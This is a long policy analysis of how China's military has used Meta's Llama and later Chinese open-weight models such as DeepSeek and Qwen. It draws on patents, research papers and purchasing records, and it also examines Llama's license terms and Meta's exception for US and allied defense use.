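Norinco's proposal is weaker evidence than the AVIC simulation, because Cheung reports the benefits the researchers expect but no test results. The idea is reasonable, since invented facts do less immediate harm in an exercise than in an intelligence report, and an instructor can stop the exercise if the simulated enemy behaves absurdly. The subtler risk is that trainees learn to beat an opponent whose behavior comes from Llama's general training text rather than from knowledge of how a real enemy fights.

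### Patent applications that name Llama

Haver found three patent applications from PLA institutions in late 2024 that name Meta's models:

| Filed | Applicant | Purpose | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Systems Engineering Institute, Academy of Military Sciences | Summarizing open-source intelligence | Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 7B, plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Chinese developers |
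| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Processing satellite images | Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B |
| December 2024 | Military Science Information Research Center, Academy of Military Sciences | Writing Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama and BLOOM, plus ChatGLM, Qwen and a Baichuan model from China |

Code Llama is Meta's version of Llama 2 for programming, and BLOOM is an open model from an international research project called BigScience.

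A model's name in a patent application is poor evidence that the applicants used it. The September application names three Google DeepMind models, Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which the company never released to the public, so the Systems Engineering Institute almost certainly did not run them. Applicants often list many examples to make a patent cover as many versions of an invention as possible, and Llama may be on the list for the same reason.

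The October application is more specific and refers repeatedly to two particular 7-billion-weight models. In its example, a user asks for information about reconnaissance targets. The system works out that the task requires satellite survey data and images, prepares the data and analyzes the target area. The invention's title describes automatically generating a work process with a "lightweight" language model, so Llama's role was probably to plan the steps while other software handled the images. The diagrams also contain OpenAI's logo, but Haver could not tell whether the university used any OpenAI product.

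Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, is the first inventor named on the December application. In it, his group argued for a specialized model much as it had in the ChatBIT article, saying that general models lack the understanding and judgment that military open-source intelligence requires. Six months after that article, the group still considered Llama an option but now listed it beside three Chinese models.

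DataExa, a Chinese company that lists PLA theater commands, the navy and the army among its clients, sells a "military large model" called Tianji. In October 2023 it announced that it had developed Tianji on a software platform that includes Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM, a Chinese open model. But a video from the following month shows Tianji's intelligence chatbot running on ChatGLM, and the company's September 2024 patent application uses Alibaba's Qwen as its starting point. So even if a PLA unit uses Tianji, it may not be using Llama.

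Cheung calls Llama a preferred model for Chinese military and security work. That is hard to establish from papers chosen because they involve Llama, and other Chinese defense researchers were using different models at the time. In *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction* (2024), Zhao, Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at an institute of a state-owned missile manufacturer, fine-tuned a model from the Chinese GLM family to extract names, relationships and events from text. In June 2024, the Academy of Military Sciences' War Research Institute filed a patent application that proposed using OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo to build a data set of political and economic events. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers had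 also trained Chinese systems on outputs from newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From experiments to systems in service

The ChatBIT article and the AVIC study are evidence that researchers adapted or used Llama in experiments. The Norinco paper and the patent applications describe designs, some of which the researchers may also have built. None of these documents shows a PLA unit using a Llama-based system in its daily work.

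Pomfret and Pang note that ChatBIT's developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. The developers listed strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses to explore. Cheung reports that they considered ChatBIT ready to answer military questions and support operations, but they were judging their own model, partly by its BLEU and ROUGE scores.

Other researchers at Geng's center were more cautious. In the same journal issue as the ChatBIT article, Wu, Guo and Hou (2024) wrote that models that handle images and sound might help analysts study public video and audio but were not yet ready for direct use. In *类ChatGPT赋能指挥控制的情报提升和情报局限* (2024), Sun, Li and colleagues expected ChatGPT-like tools in command systems to improve intelligence greatly, but warned that the tools' limitations could lead to catastrophe. The center may still have tried ChatBIT,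 but these articles suggest that it had not decided to use language models widely.

Secondhand accounts sometimes don't distinguish research from use. One of Cheung's headings describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text beneath it describes the AVIC simulation and police applications still under study, for instance in the city of Yueqing. In Pomfret and Pang's story, Cheung is more careful and speaks of PLA experts "researching and trying to leverage" open models.

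Purchasing records would be somewhat better evidence, because a buyer has to commit money. Haver found three likely cases of the PLA or the defense industry buying or seeking generative AI for intelligence work, but does not mention Llama in any of them. One was a system to detect early signs of infectious disease from online data. Another tender called for compatibility with an OpenAI interface. The best evidence would be a unit's own account of working with such a system.

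The public record can also understate what the PLA has. Research takes months to publish, so the papers describe models that are already old. When Cheung's article appeared in November 2024, Llama 3.2 was five weeks old and had not yet appeared in the relevant Chinese research. Secrecy also keeps some work out of the public record. The ChatBIT team could publish partly because its data came from the internet. A team that had connected Llama to secret documents would have good reason to publish nothing. The lack of a known Llama-based system in service is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

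US Army researchers used an open model on classified networks in October 2022 and published their account two years later. If a PLA unit had started using a Llama-based system in late 2024, then with a similar delay an article about it might only now be appearing, if the PLA allowed one at all.

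## Llama's license and Meta's exception for American and allied defense

When Reuters asked about ChatBIT, a Meta spokesperson said military applications violate Llama's terms of use, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defense agencies could use Llama.

### From a research license to a list of forbidden uses

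The first Llama's research license prohibited commercial use. Copies of the license that still circulate with the model also prohibit use for military purposes or surveillance.

With Llama 2, Meta dropped vetting and added an acceptable use policy. Anyone who downloads the model accepts both the policy and a license that covers copying, modifying and distributing the model. Later versions work the same way. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) was the newest license when the ChatBIT story appeared.

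Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model to break the law, endanger people, or deceive people, and it requires telling end users about a system's known dangers. The rules on endangering people cover military and warfare applications, nuclear industries, espionage, and anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for military goods and technical data. Anyone who uses the model also promises not to let others use it for these prohibited purposes.

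The military clause is ambiguous. It appears in a list of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", and the policy does not define "military". On a narrow reading, it forbids only military work that could hurt someone, so a chatbot that answers questions about a foreign laboratory might be acceptable. On a broad reading, it forbids any work for an army, even a program that sorts repair manuals. Meta's reply to Reuters fits the broad reading, as does its later decision to give American agencies special permission for uses as mild as aircraft maintenance.

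### Which terms covered ChatBIT

The evidence suggests that ChatBIT's developers used the first Llama. If so, the acceptable use policy did not govern their work, because Meta wrote it for Llama 2. The research license would have applied if the team had obtained the model from Meta. A journal article about an experimental chatbot is arguably noncommercial research, as the license required, but a chatbot for military intelligence could hardly have complied with the license's ban on military purposes.

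Meta's position is weaker if the team used a leaked copy. A license is an agreement, and someone who took the file from BitTorrent never agreed to one. Meta would have had to rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether weights can be copyrighted. American law protects works by human authors, but an algorithm sets the weights. Meta could answer that its engineers chose the data and designed the training. In March 2023, Meta acted as if copyright applies by sending GitHub, a website for sharing code, a copyright complaint about a program that downloaded the leaked files.

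If the team used Llama 2 instead, the policy applied, and on the broad reading Meta had a straightforward claim, though it would still have had to enforce that claim.

### Enforcing the terms against a foreign army

To enforce a license, a developer has to learn of the breach, find a court with power over the user, and win an order that covers the copies the user already has.

Meta often learns of a breach only by chance. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see a downloaded model's prompts or outputs unless users publish them or send them to Meta. In the Llama 2 policy, Meta therefore asks people to report violations. ChatBIT's developers published an article about their work, but Reuters did not report it until about five months later. Model developers also disclose little about how they enforce their policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation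 Models* (2024) describes a 2023 review of ten leading developers, which found that all ten published their rules on use but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Meta would also have difficulty suing a foreign military for breaching the license. The Llama 2 license sends disputes to California courts, but under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, foreign states and their armed forces are generally immune from lawsuits in the United States. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state's activity is commercial if it is the kind of thing private parties do, whatever the state's purpose. Meta could argue that downloading software under a standard license qualifies, even when an army does it. But it would also have to connect its claim to the United States, for example by showing that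 the breach had a direct effect there, which would be difficult if the breach involved a chatbot running in Beijing. Meta could sue in China instead, but it would need a Chinese court to rule for an American company against the Chinese military's own researchers.

Even if Meta won in court, it might achieve little. The license requires a user who has broken it to delete Llama once Meta ends the agreement, and a judge could order the same, but nobody outside the PLA could check whether an isolated network still held a copy. Damages would also be hard to collect. Meta gives Llama away, so it would struggle to show a financial loss, and the immunity law separately protects a foreign military's property from seizure. Meta could refuse to let the team download Llama from its website, but its FAQ lists a dozen other companies that host or distribute its models.

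The license is easier to enforce against an American company. Employees may report a breach, a court can order the company to pay, and the company has customers to lose. The company also needs the rights a license grants. Gupta (2025) notes in *Demystifying Hugging Face Licenses* that a license can determine whether someone may publish derivatives or commercialize research later. An army that keeps its model secret has little need for either right. Before November 2024, Llama's military clause therefore probably restrained American defense contractors more than it restrained the PLA.

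The policy did not stop every American user. The US Army research center behind TRACLM built one version of the model from Llama 2 before Meta announced the exception. On the broad reading, this breached the policy unless the center had separate permission.

### The announcement of November 4, 2024

Reuters published its ChatBIT story on November 1, according to GZERO Media. Three days later, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US government agencies, including those working on defense and national security, and to private companies supporting them.

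Clegg named 14 partners. They included military suppliers such as Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir, cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and consulting firms such as Deloitte. He also described what some of them were doing:

- Oracle was using Llama to combine information from aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.
- Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and builds AI tools for the government, was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities.
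- Lockheed Martin was using it to write code, analyze data and improve business processes.
- Amazon and Microsoft were hosting it on secure clouds for sensitive government data, and IBM was supplying it to national security agencies that run their own data centers.

Some of this is ordinary office work for a military customer. Planning operations is much closer to combat and would need special permission under almost any reading of the Llama policy.

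Meta's exception was probably not a reaction to the Reuters story, despite the timing. In *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, Meyer (2024) points out that Meta could hardly have assembled so many partners in a couple of days. Clegg's post supports this, because he wrote that Lockheed Martin had already incorporated Llama into its AI tools. Either Meta had given permission earlier or Lockheed Martin had begun without it. Meyer does think that Meta was partly trying to answer the kind of criticism that followed the Reuters story, in which American politicians complained that open models help China.

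### An exception outside the written policy

Meta did not rewrite its policy to match the announcement. Llama 4 came out five months later, and its policy still forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, according to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of license texts. The Llama 3 policy on Meta's developer website contains the same clause. Heise's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes* says the terms forbid military use except by US authorities and their partners. This fairly describes Meta's practice, but the clause itself does not contain the exception.

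Meta apparently grants permission separately. In its FAQ, Meta invites government agencies, their partners and others to write in if the license or policy forbids what they want to do, and promises to consider requests case by case. The commentary *Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* argues that the November decision appears to contravene Meta's own policy. Legally, the two need not conflict, because the policy binds the people who use Llama and Meta is free to offer someone else different terms. But someone who read only the policy would misunderstand what Meta permits.

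The arrangement also leaves small contractors that Clegg did not name unsure whether they count as partners of a national security agency. They must decide for themselves or write to Meta and wait for an answer. The announcement does not list the military tasks that remain forbidden. Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security are responsible for doing so ethically and in line with international law. He cited the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding statement that the United States launched in 2023. Meta therefore left the limits on military use largely to the governments that receive the permission.

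### Allies and the basis for permission

Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" without listing them. His successor, Joel Kaplan, named countries in September 2025 in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025). He wrote that since late 2024 Meta had also allowed national security uses in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes partnership. He added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Galvin (2025) reported the same list for Euronews. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider more countries in consultation with the US government.

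An older condition, which Kaplan does not mention, complicates the European part of the exception. According to Meta's FAQ, the policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 do not license the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to companies and individuals based in the EU. People there can still use finished products from companies based elsewhere. A German contractor might therefore need additional permission to build a system on Llama 4, while the German army could buy one from an American firm.

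Whether a military may use Llama now depends on which country it belongs to. Suppose mechanics in the French, Polish and Chinese air forces all want to use Llama to search the same kind of repair manual, with the same risk of injury. Meta has given France permission. Poland belongs to NATO, but Kaplan listed NATO itself and only some of its members, so the Polish air force might have to ask. The Chinese air force has no permission. The American military may use Llama even to plan operations, which is far more dangerous than searching a manual.

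Meta's restriction on critical infrastructure depends on the activity. Its FAQ explains that no company may use Llama to operate an electric grid, even one that a government has certified for such work. A certified electricity company may still use Llama for other tasks. The military clause also reads like a restriction on an activity, but Meta applies it according to the user's nationality and connections.

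Meta's terms had always depended partly on who the user was. The Llama 2 license already required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate license, which kept the model from Meta's largest competitors. But that condition protects Meta's business. Under the military exception, Meta, a private company, decides which countries' armed forces may use its model and consults one government about adding more.

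### Meta's reasons and its critics

Clegg's main argument was that the world would settle on a common open AI standard, as it has with the Linux and Android operating systems, and that this standard should be American rather than Chinese. Government use would presumably help because contractors would build tools and expertise around Llama. He also argued that open software had long helped the United States build its military, and that an American company should support its country's security.

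Kaplan also argued that an agency can run Llama on its own machines and fine-tune it on secret material. Both advantages come from having the weights, so a Chinese military team gets them too.

Clegg's claim that Llama would support American security is in tension with what Meta had told Reuters days earlier. Meta had called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI and how quickly Chinese companies were releasing open models. Meta could answer that it was offering Americans newer versions, and that an old 13-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to their value. But anyone in China could also obtain the newer weights, so the American side's advantages were legal permission and help from experienced contractors.

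The evidence for the standards argument is mixed. In October 2026 Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than every Western one except Meta's Muse Spark Open and another American model, both released that week. So American agencies' use of Llama did not keep American open models in the lead. But Lambert's count also suggests that Clegg was right to warn that Chinese developers were racing to overtake American ones. Keeping Llama from the US military would not obviously have slowed them.

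Critics disagree about what Meta did wrong. Some object that Llama is not open source. Meyer reports that Llama's usage restrictions and undisclosed training data kept it from meeting two then-recent definitions of open-source AI, one from the Linux Foundation and one from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. An exception for American agencies does not resolve this objection, because the Linux Foundation's definition requires that anyone be able to reuse and improve the model, which, taken literally, would include the PLA.

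Others are uneasy about the military use itself. Social Media Today noted that Meta was also developing headsets for soldiers with Anduril, and complained that the company had moved "a little too fast" from being a channel for foreign manipulation to equipping the army. The headsets may give Meta a commercial motive for the exception, since it can build a defense business around them even though it gives Llama away. But Meta could have that motive and also believe the exception is right, so the motive does not settle whether the exception was justified.

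*Meta Now Allows Military Agencies to Access Its AI Software* raises a different concern about people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Some of those services run on Llama, which gives their users some connection to a military technology. Using a chat assistant built on Llama does not by itself help an army, but supplying training data might. The concern is therefore stronger for Meta's newer models. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists information from Meta's products and services among the training data. People who posted that information may have contributed a little to a model that armed forces can download, most of them probably without thinking about it.

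American politicians have mostly complained about China's access rather than America's. Meyer reports that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT as a reason for stricter export controls.

### What American forces have done with open-weight models

Most of the public evidence about Llama in American defense comes from companies with an interest in promoting it. Clegg's examples show that contractors were building tools with Llama, including a version that Scale AI named Defense Llama, but not that military units relied on them. Kaplan described a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command to speed up routine repairs with AI and augmented and virtual reality. The American evidence is stronger than the Chinese evidence because Meta and its partners openly discuss named military customers, but public accounts of soldiers using Llama every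 day are scarce in both countries.

The US government approved Llama for federal agencies a day before Meta announced the 2025 extension to allies, according to The Sun Malaysia. The approval removed a bureaucratic obstacle to obtaining the model, but it does not show how many agencies went on to use it.

American developers can also use OpenAI's open-weight models. CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research center, mentions a WIRED article about strong interest in them from the US military and defense contractors. Kaplan lists EdgeRunner AI among Meta's partners for bringing Llama to allies, but the company built its 20-billion-weight military model on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A contractor with a good set of military questions and answers can use it to fine-tune a different base model in days or weeks. Meta's permission therefore matters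 less to contractors than it did in 2024, because they have good alternatives that do not require it.

### Other open models' terms

Many of those alternatives use one of two standard software licenses, MIT or Apache 2.0. Both allow any use, including military use, as long as people who pass the software on keep the license and copyright notices.

| Model | Released | License | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
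| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 2023–2025 | Meta's own | Forbidden without Meta's permission |
| DeepSeek-V3, first version | December 2024 | DeepSeek's own | Forbidden |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MIT | Not restricted |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Not restricted |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy | No specific restriction, but users must obey the law |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No specific restriction |

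The Chinese company DeepSeek once had a stricter rule than Meta. Its own license forbade all military use, whether or not it risked injury. DeepSeek dropped the clause when it adopted the MIT license for R1. OpenAI still sets more detailed rules for its hosted models.

Users can also lose track of license terms as developers build on one another's models. Along with R1, DeepSeek released two Llama derivatives trained on R1's outputs. It labeled them with the MIT license, but noted in the accompanying text that the original models were covered by Meta's license. A user who reads only the label would not learn that Meta forbids military use of the base model.

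Meta now releases the weights of some models and withholds others. In August 2026 it promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), but it took until mid-October. In September, Meta would not tell Constantin whether it would also release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.3. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed. Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, headed Scale AI when it was fine-tuning Llama for national security agencies. An American agency that wants Meta's best model on its own isolated network can no longer simply download it, as it could with Llama.

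For Muse Spark Open, the published version of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta wrote a new license with limited commercial terms that let many developers use the model for free. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team that works on the PyTorch training software, describes extra safety training meant to make the model harder to misuse when people run it without outside filters. The post also offers tools for fine-tuning the model, which can remove that training. Even if the training stays in place, teaching a model to refuse questions about making nerve agents does not stop an army from using it for routine work such as searching repair manuals.

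Muse Glimmer has the loosest terms of any of these Meta models. Amanda Brock, head of the British industry group OpenUK, calls its license "markedly different from Llama" because it has no commercial restrictions (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). The model card warns against uses that break the law, including trade law, and refers to a separate usage policy, but the Apache license itself applies the same terms to all users, including the US Army and the PLA. The smallest version is about 17 gigabytes and runs on a good gaming computer without an internet connection. A PLA unit that downloaded it would not need Meta's permission to use it, though trade law could still make the transfer illegal.

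## The Chinese military's move to Chinese open models

While Meta was deciding which governments could use Llama, PLA units began asking suppliers for Chinese models by name. In October 2024, one unit asked for GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Beijing company Zhipu. Requests for DeepSeek multiplied in early 2025, and in May 2026 one project specified four Chinese model families. The requests described below show that when units began to spend money on language models, they mostly asked for Chinese ones. None of the requests mentions Llama, so they don't show that units were replacing it.

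### Where the purchasing records come from

PLA units publish unclassified requests for bids online, partly to attract companies that have never worked for the military. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of CSET, a Georgetown research center, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, had a language model translate them, and read a large subset themselves. Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The buyers were probably paying for prototypes and did not expect all of them to succeed.

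That collection ends just before DeepSeek released R1, its best-known model, in January 2025. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, also covers the period since. They drew on thousands of documents from three years, but they chose their examples to support limits on chip exports, which a House committee was about to discuss. They do not say how many requests named each model.

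Two reviews appeared in the same week of October 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, covers six months of notices. Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records. The reviews are not fully independent, because Jamestown gave Reuters its findings early. Reuters could not verify all the notices Jamestown had seen.

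The newest evidence is in the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published on November 20. The investigation was mainly about American companies, such as Airbnb and DoorDash, that use Chinese models. It drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The two Republican chairmen also cited PLA purchasing records, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes in some detail.

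Outsiders can check little of this. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual requests because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, and Haver also keeps the original purchasing records private.

### From GLM to DeepSeek

The October 2024 request was for GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. That month, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China (OSRAC), part of the arms manufacturer Norinco, applied for its patent on a model trained with secret intelligence. According to Haver, OSRAC started from ChatGLM, an earlier member of the GLM family that Zhipu built with Tsinghua University.

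OSRAC's design uses nine data sets, including one of intelligence reports and one on tactics and strategy. The developers would fine-tune the model with a method that, like LoRA, takes little compute. They also wrote standard prompts for different jobs. Each prompt gives the model a role, such as intelligence collector or military commander, along with an instruction, the context, the data and the kind of answer wanted. The Chinese patent office granted the patent in May 2025, but the patent does not show that anyone built the system.

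DeepSeek's models reached the Chinese military before the company became famous. According to Haver, TRS, a Chinese data company with military customers, based its Tuotian model on a DeepSeek model in April 2024. TRS's annual report for that year lists the PLA's National Defense University and National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) among the customers for a version of Tuotian that analyzes open-source intelligence. DeepSeek's license at the time forbade all military use. Unless TRS had permission, DeepSeek's ban seems to have been no more effective against a Chinese contractor than Meta's was against the PLA.

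Demand grew quickly after R1's release. The first purchasing document Haver found that mentions DeepSeek is from February 2025. By late May there were more than 150 mentions in PLA and defense-industry records, well ahead of ChatGLM or Qwen, although some were repeat mentions of the same document. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. Cheung and Lau counted "dozens" of separate documents in six months. The reviews counted different things, so their figures don't conflict.

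Dozens of documents is still a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, covering everything the PLA buys there. Some of the demand may also have followed fashion. Chinese companies and government offices installed DeepSeek widely in 2025, so an officer writing a specification that spring would naturally have named it. The 2026 requests are more varied, which suggests that buyers had started to compare models or wanted to be able to switch.

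### What PLA units asked for

The table lists the requests with an available date. IANS gives no year for the two July notices, but both are probably from 2026.

| Date | Request | Models named | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | Cyber range in Anhui Province | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
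| August 2025 | Translation, question answering, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen, DeepSeek | IANS |
| May 2026 | Developing software and AI agents on an isolated network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2 | Writing and checking medical records, and helping with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
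| July 10 | Cyber range | DeepSeek | IANS |

Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and MiniMax makes the models of the same name. The May 2026 project required all four families to work without internet access, which rules out hosted versions.

McFaul and Bresnick describe two more requests without dating them. One was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. As in AVIC's jamming study, the language model would presumably set the tasks while other software made the quick adjustments. The other was for a DeepSeek model to work with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

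Much of the rest is office work. A civilian hospital could publish nearly the same medical-records notice, and many companies want translation and document writing. Language models already do these tasks well, so the PLA is more likely to have working systems for them than for commanding drones.

The PLA laboratory's May 2025 request may have involved Llama. The laboratory asked for "DeepSeek-70B", but DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so it probably meant the larger of the two Llama derivatives released with R1, which is a Meta model that DeepSeek trained further.

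### One cyber range or two

A cyber range is a closed network on which people practice attacking and defending computers. The unit in Anhui wanted one that worked with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS quotes the same two phrases from the July 10 notice in the House report, but does not name the unit.

The shared wording suggests a connection. PLA buyers sometimes publish requirements for comment before they invite bids, so one project can produce several notices. If the July notice dates from 2025, it could easily be the next step of the Anhui project. If it dates from 2026, the two are 16 months apart, and a second unit may have copied the first one's text. The buyer's name or a project number would show whether they are the same project. Without either, it is safer to count one cyber range.

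DeepSeek could realistically be used in cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026 with a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. But DeepSeek is no longer the obvious choice. In September 2026, according to the committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

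### Why PLA authors favor Chinese models

PLA authors most often cite control as a reason. Cheung and Lau describe a wish for "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning that China should not depend on foreign technology for important computing. This is a strong argument against a hosted American service but a weaker one against Llama, which Meta cannot switch off. With a Chinese model, the PLA can at least turn to the developer if something goes wrong.

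Politics is probably another reason for the move. Haver cites researchers at a Chinese police university who warned that ChatGPT, trained largely on English text, could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Chinese developers have to make their models acceptable to the Communist Party. Haver points out that this requirement could hurt the PLA, since a model that avoids unwelcome conclusions may give commanders less objective intelligence.

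Another common argument for DeepSeek is its low cost. Landship's *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek, emphasizes that the model is much cheaper to train and run. Landship is a contractor that sells AI systems for military vehicles, so the paper is partly advertising. According to one NUDT article cited by Cheung and Lau, DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than models of GPT-4's class. OpenAI has not published how much energy GPT-4 took to train, so the comparison must rest on an estimate. Low cost also does not explain why a unit would prefer DeepSeek to Llama, which is free as well.

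A more specific reason is compatibility with Chinese chips. PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's chips, which are less powerful than Nvidia's best. Some buyers require all their software to run on domestic equipment. In a 2025 notice about an online teaching platform, *软件开发服务采购项目需求参数公示*, NUDT required everything the supplier wrote to run on Chinese hardware and software. Suppliers can meet such a rule more easily with a model that already runs well on Huawei chips.

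The PLA has not given up American chips. The laboratory that asked for H100s in May 2025 wanted these export-controlled chips to run models with Chinese names. Reuters found 35 patent applications from NUDT and seven other universities with defense ties that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. These applications are a poor guide to what the PLA buys now, because they covered two years and some of the Nvidia chips may have been bought before the United States restricted them in 2022. Cheung told Reuters that more contractors were advertising all-Chinese hardware in 2025, but Reuters could not confirm this.

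Chinese models had also become good enough to choose on merit. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), Chinese language models narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024. When the ChatBIT team chose its base model, the first Llama was among the best downloadable models. A team choosing in 2025 could get a better model from a Chinese company, under a license that allowed military use.

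### What PLA authors doubt

The military institutes that support DeepSeek also want more testing. According to Cheung and Lau, researchers found that a version of DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defense research institutes that evaluated the model reported that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress. The tests were too small for firm conclusions. For example, if a model makes one serious mistake in every 50 decisions on average, a test of 20 decisions will miss the problem about two-thirds of the time.

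Some of the PLA literature also seems to contain errors about the models. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy reportedly considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and V3 more suitable because it is more compact. But DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two are the same size. At one byte per weight, either would need at least 11 Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, which no small drone could carry. The comparison makes sense only if the researchers meant one of the much smaller derivatives. Either they or Cheung and Lau may have mixed up the names.

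Other PLA authors worry about openness itself, because an enemy can download the same weights, look for inputs that make the model fail, and try them against the PLA's version. A weakness in the base model may survive fine-tuning. Authors at NUDT proposed watermarks, stronger login checks and a system in which several parties verify the model. These could help against leaks and tampering, but they would not stop an enemy from studying the public version.

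Another concern is that people will trust answers whose origin they cannot trace, especially in decisions to use lethal force. Cheung and Lau report that the institutes want to preserve human authority. But an officer with a few seconds to approve a recommendation may exercise little judgment, so whether humans keep that authority in practice depends on how a unit uses the system.

### Who wins the contracts

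Private companies have won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau found for DeepSeek-based tools. McFaul and colleagues saw a similar pattern among repeat suppliers of military AI in 2023 and 2024. Cheung and Lau think state companies may be slower to adopt new technology. Because DeepSeek is free, suppliers compete mainly on how quickly they can install it, connect it to the customer's data and get it running on approved hardware.

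Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a company in northern China, won one of the biggest PLA contracts. It builds computers around Huawei chips and has clearance for classified projects. Cheung and Lau report defense contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (several million dollars), all for AI hardware. A company like this earns its money mostly from the machines that run the free model.

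100 Trust also shows why contracts are an uncertain measure of ability. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Charles Sun, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military purchasing for a year for submitting falsified bidding documents. Sun argues that the demand for fast installation rewards both capable firms and firms that exaggerate. This is plausible, although one ban cannot show how common the problem is. Sun also overstates some of the evidence by describing hundreds of tenders as specific to DeepSeek, when Cheung and Lau counted only dozens.

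The models' developers may have no part in these sales, since any contractor can download DeepSeek or Qwen. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but a tender that names DeepSeek does not show this.

The House committees report a possible link between the PLA and Zhipu. People associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which is thought to handle electronic spying, visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the two, but do not say what the visitors discussed.

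### From a request to a working system

A purchase request shows which model a unit wanted, although the supplier may deliver another. It is weaker evidence of use than a contract, because the unit may never have found a supplier. Probasco and colleagues note that the 9,000 requests they studied do not show whether the PLA adopted the results. The House committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, according to IANS.

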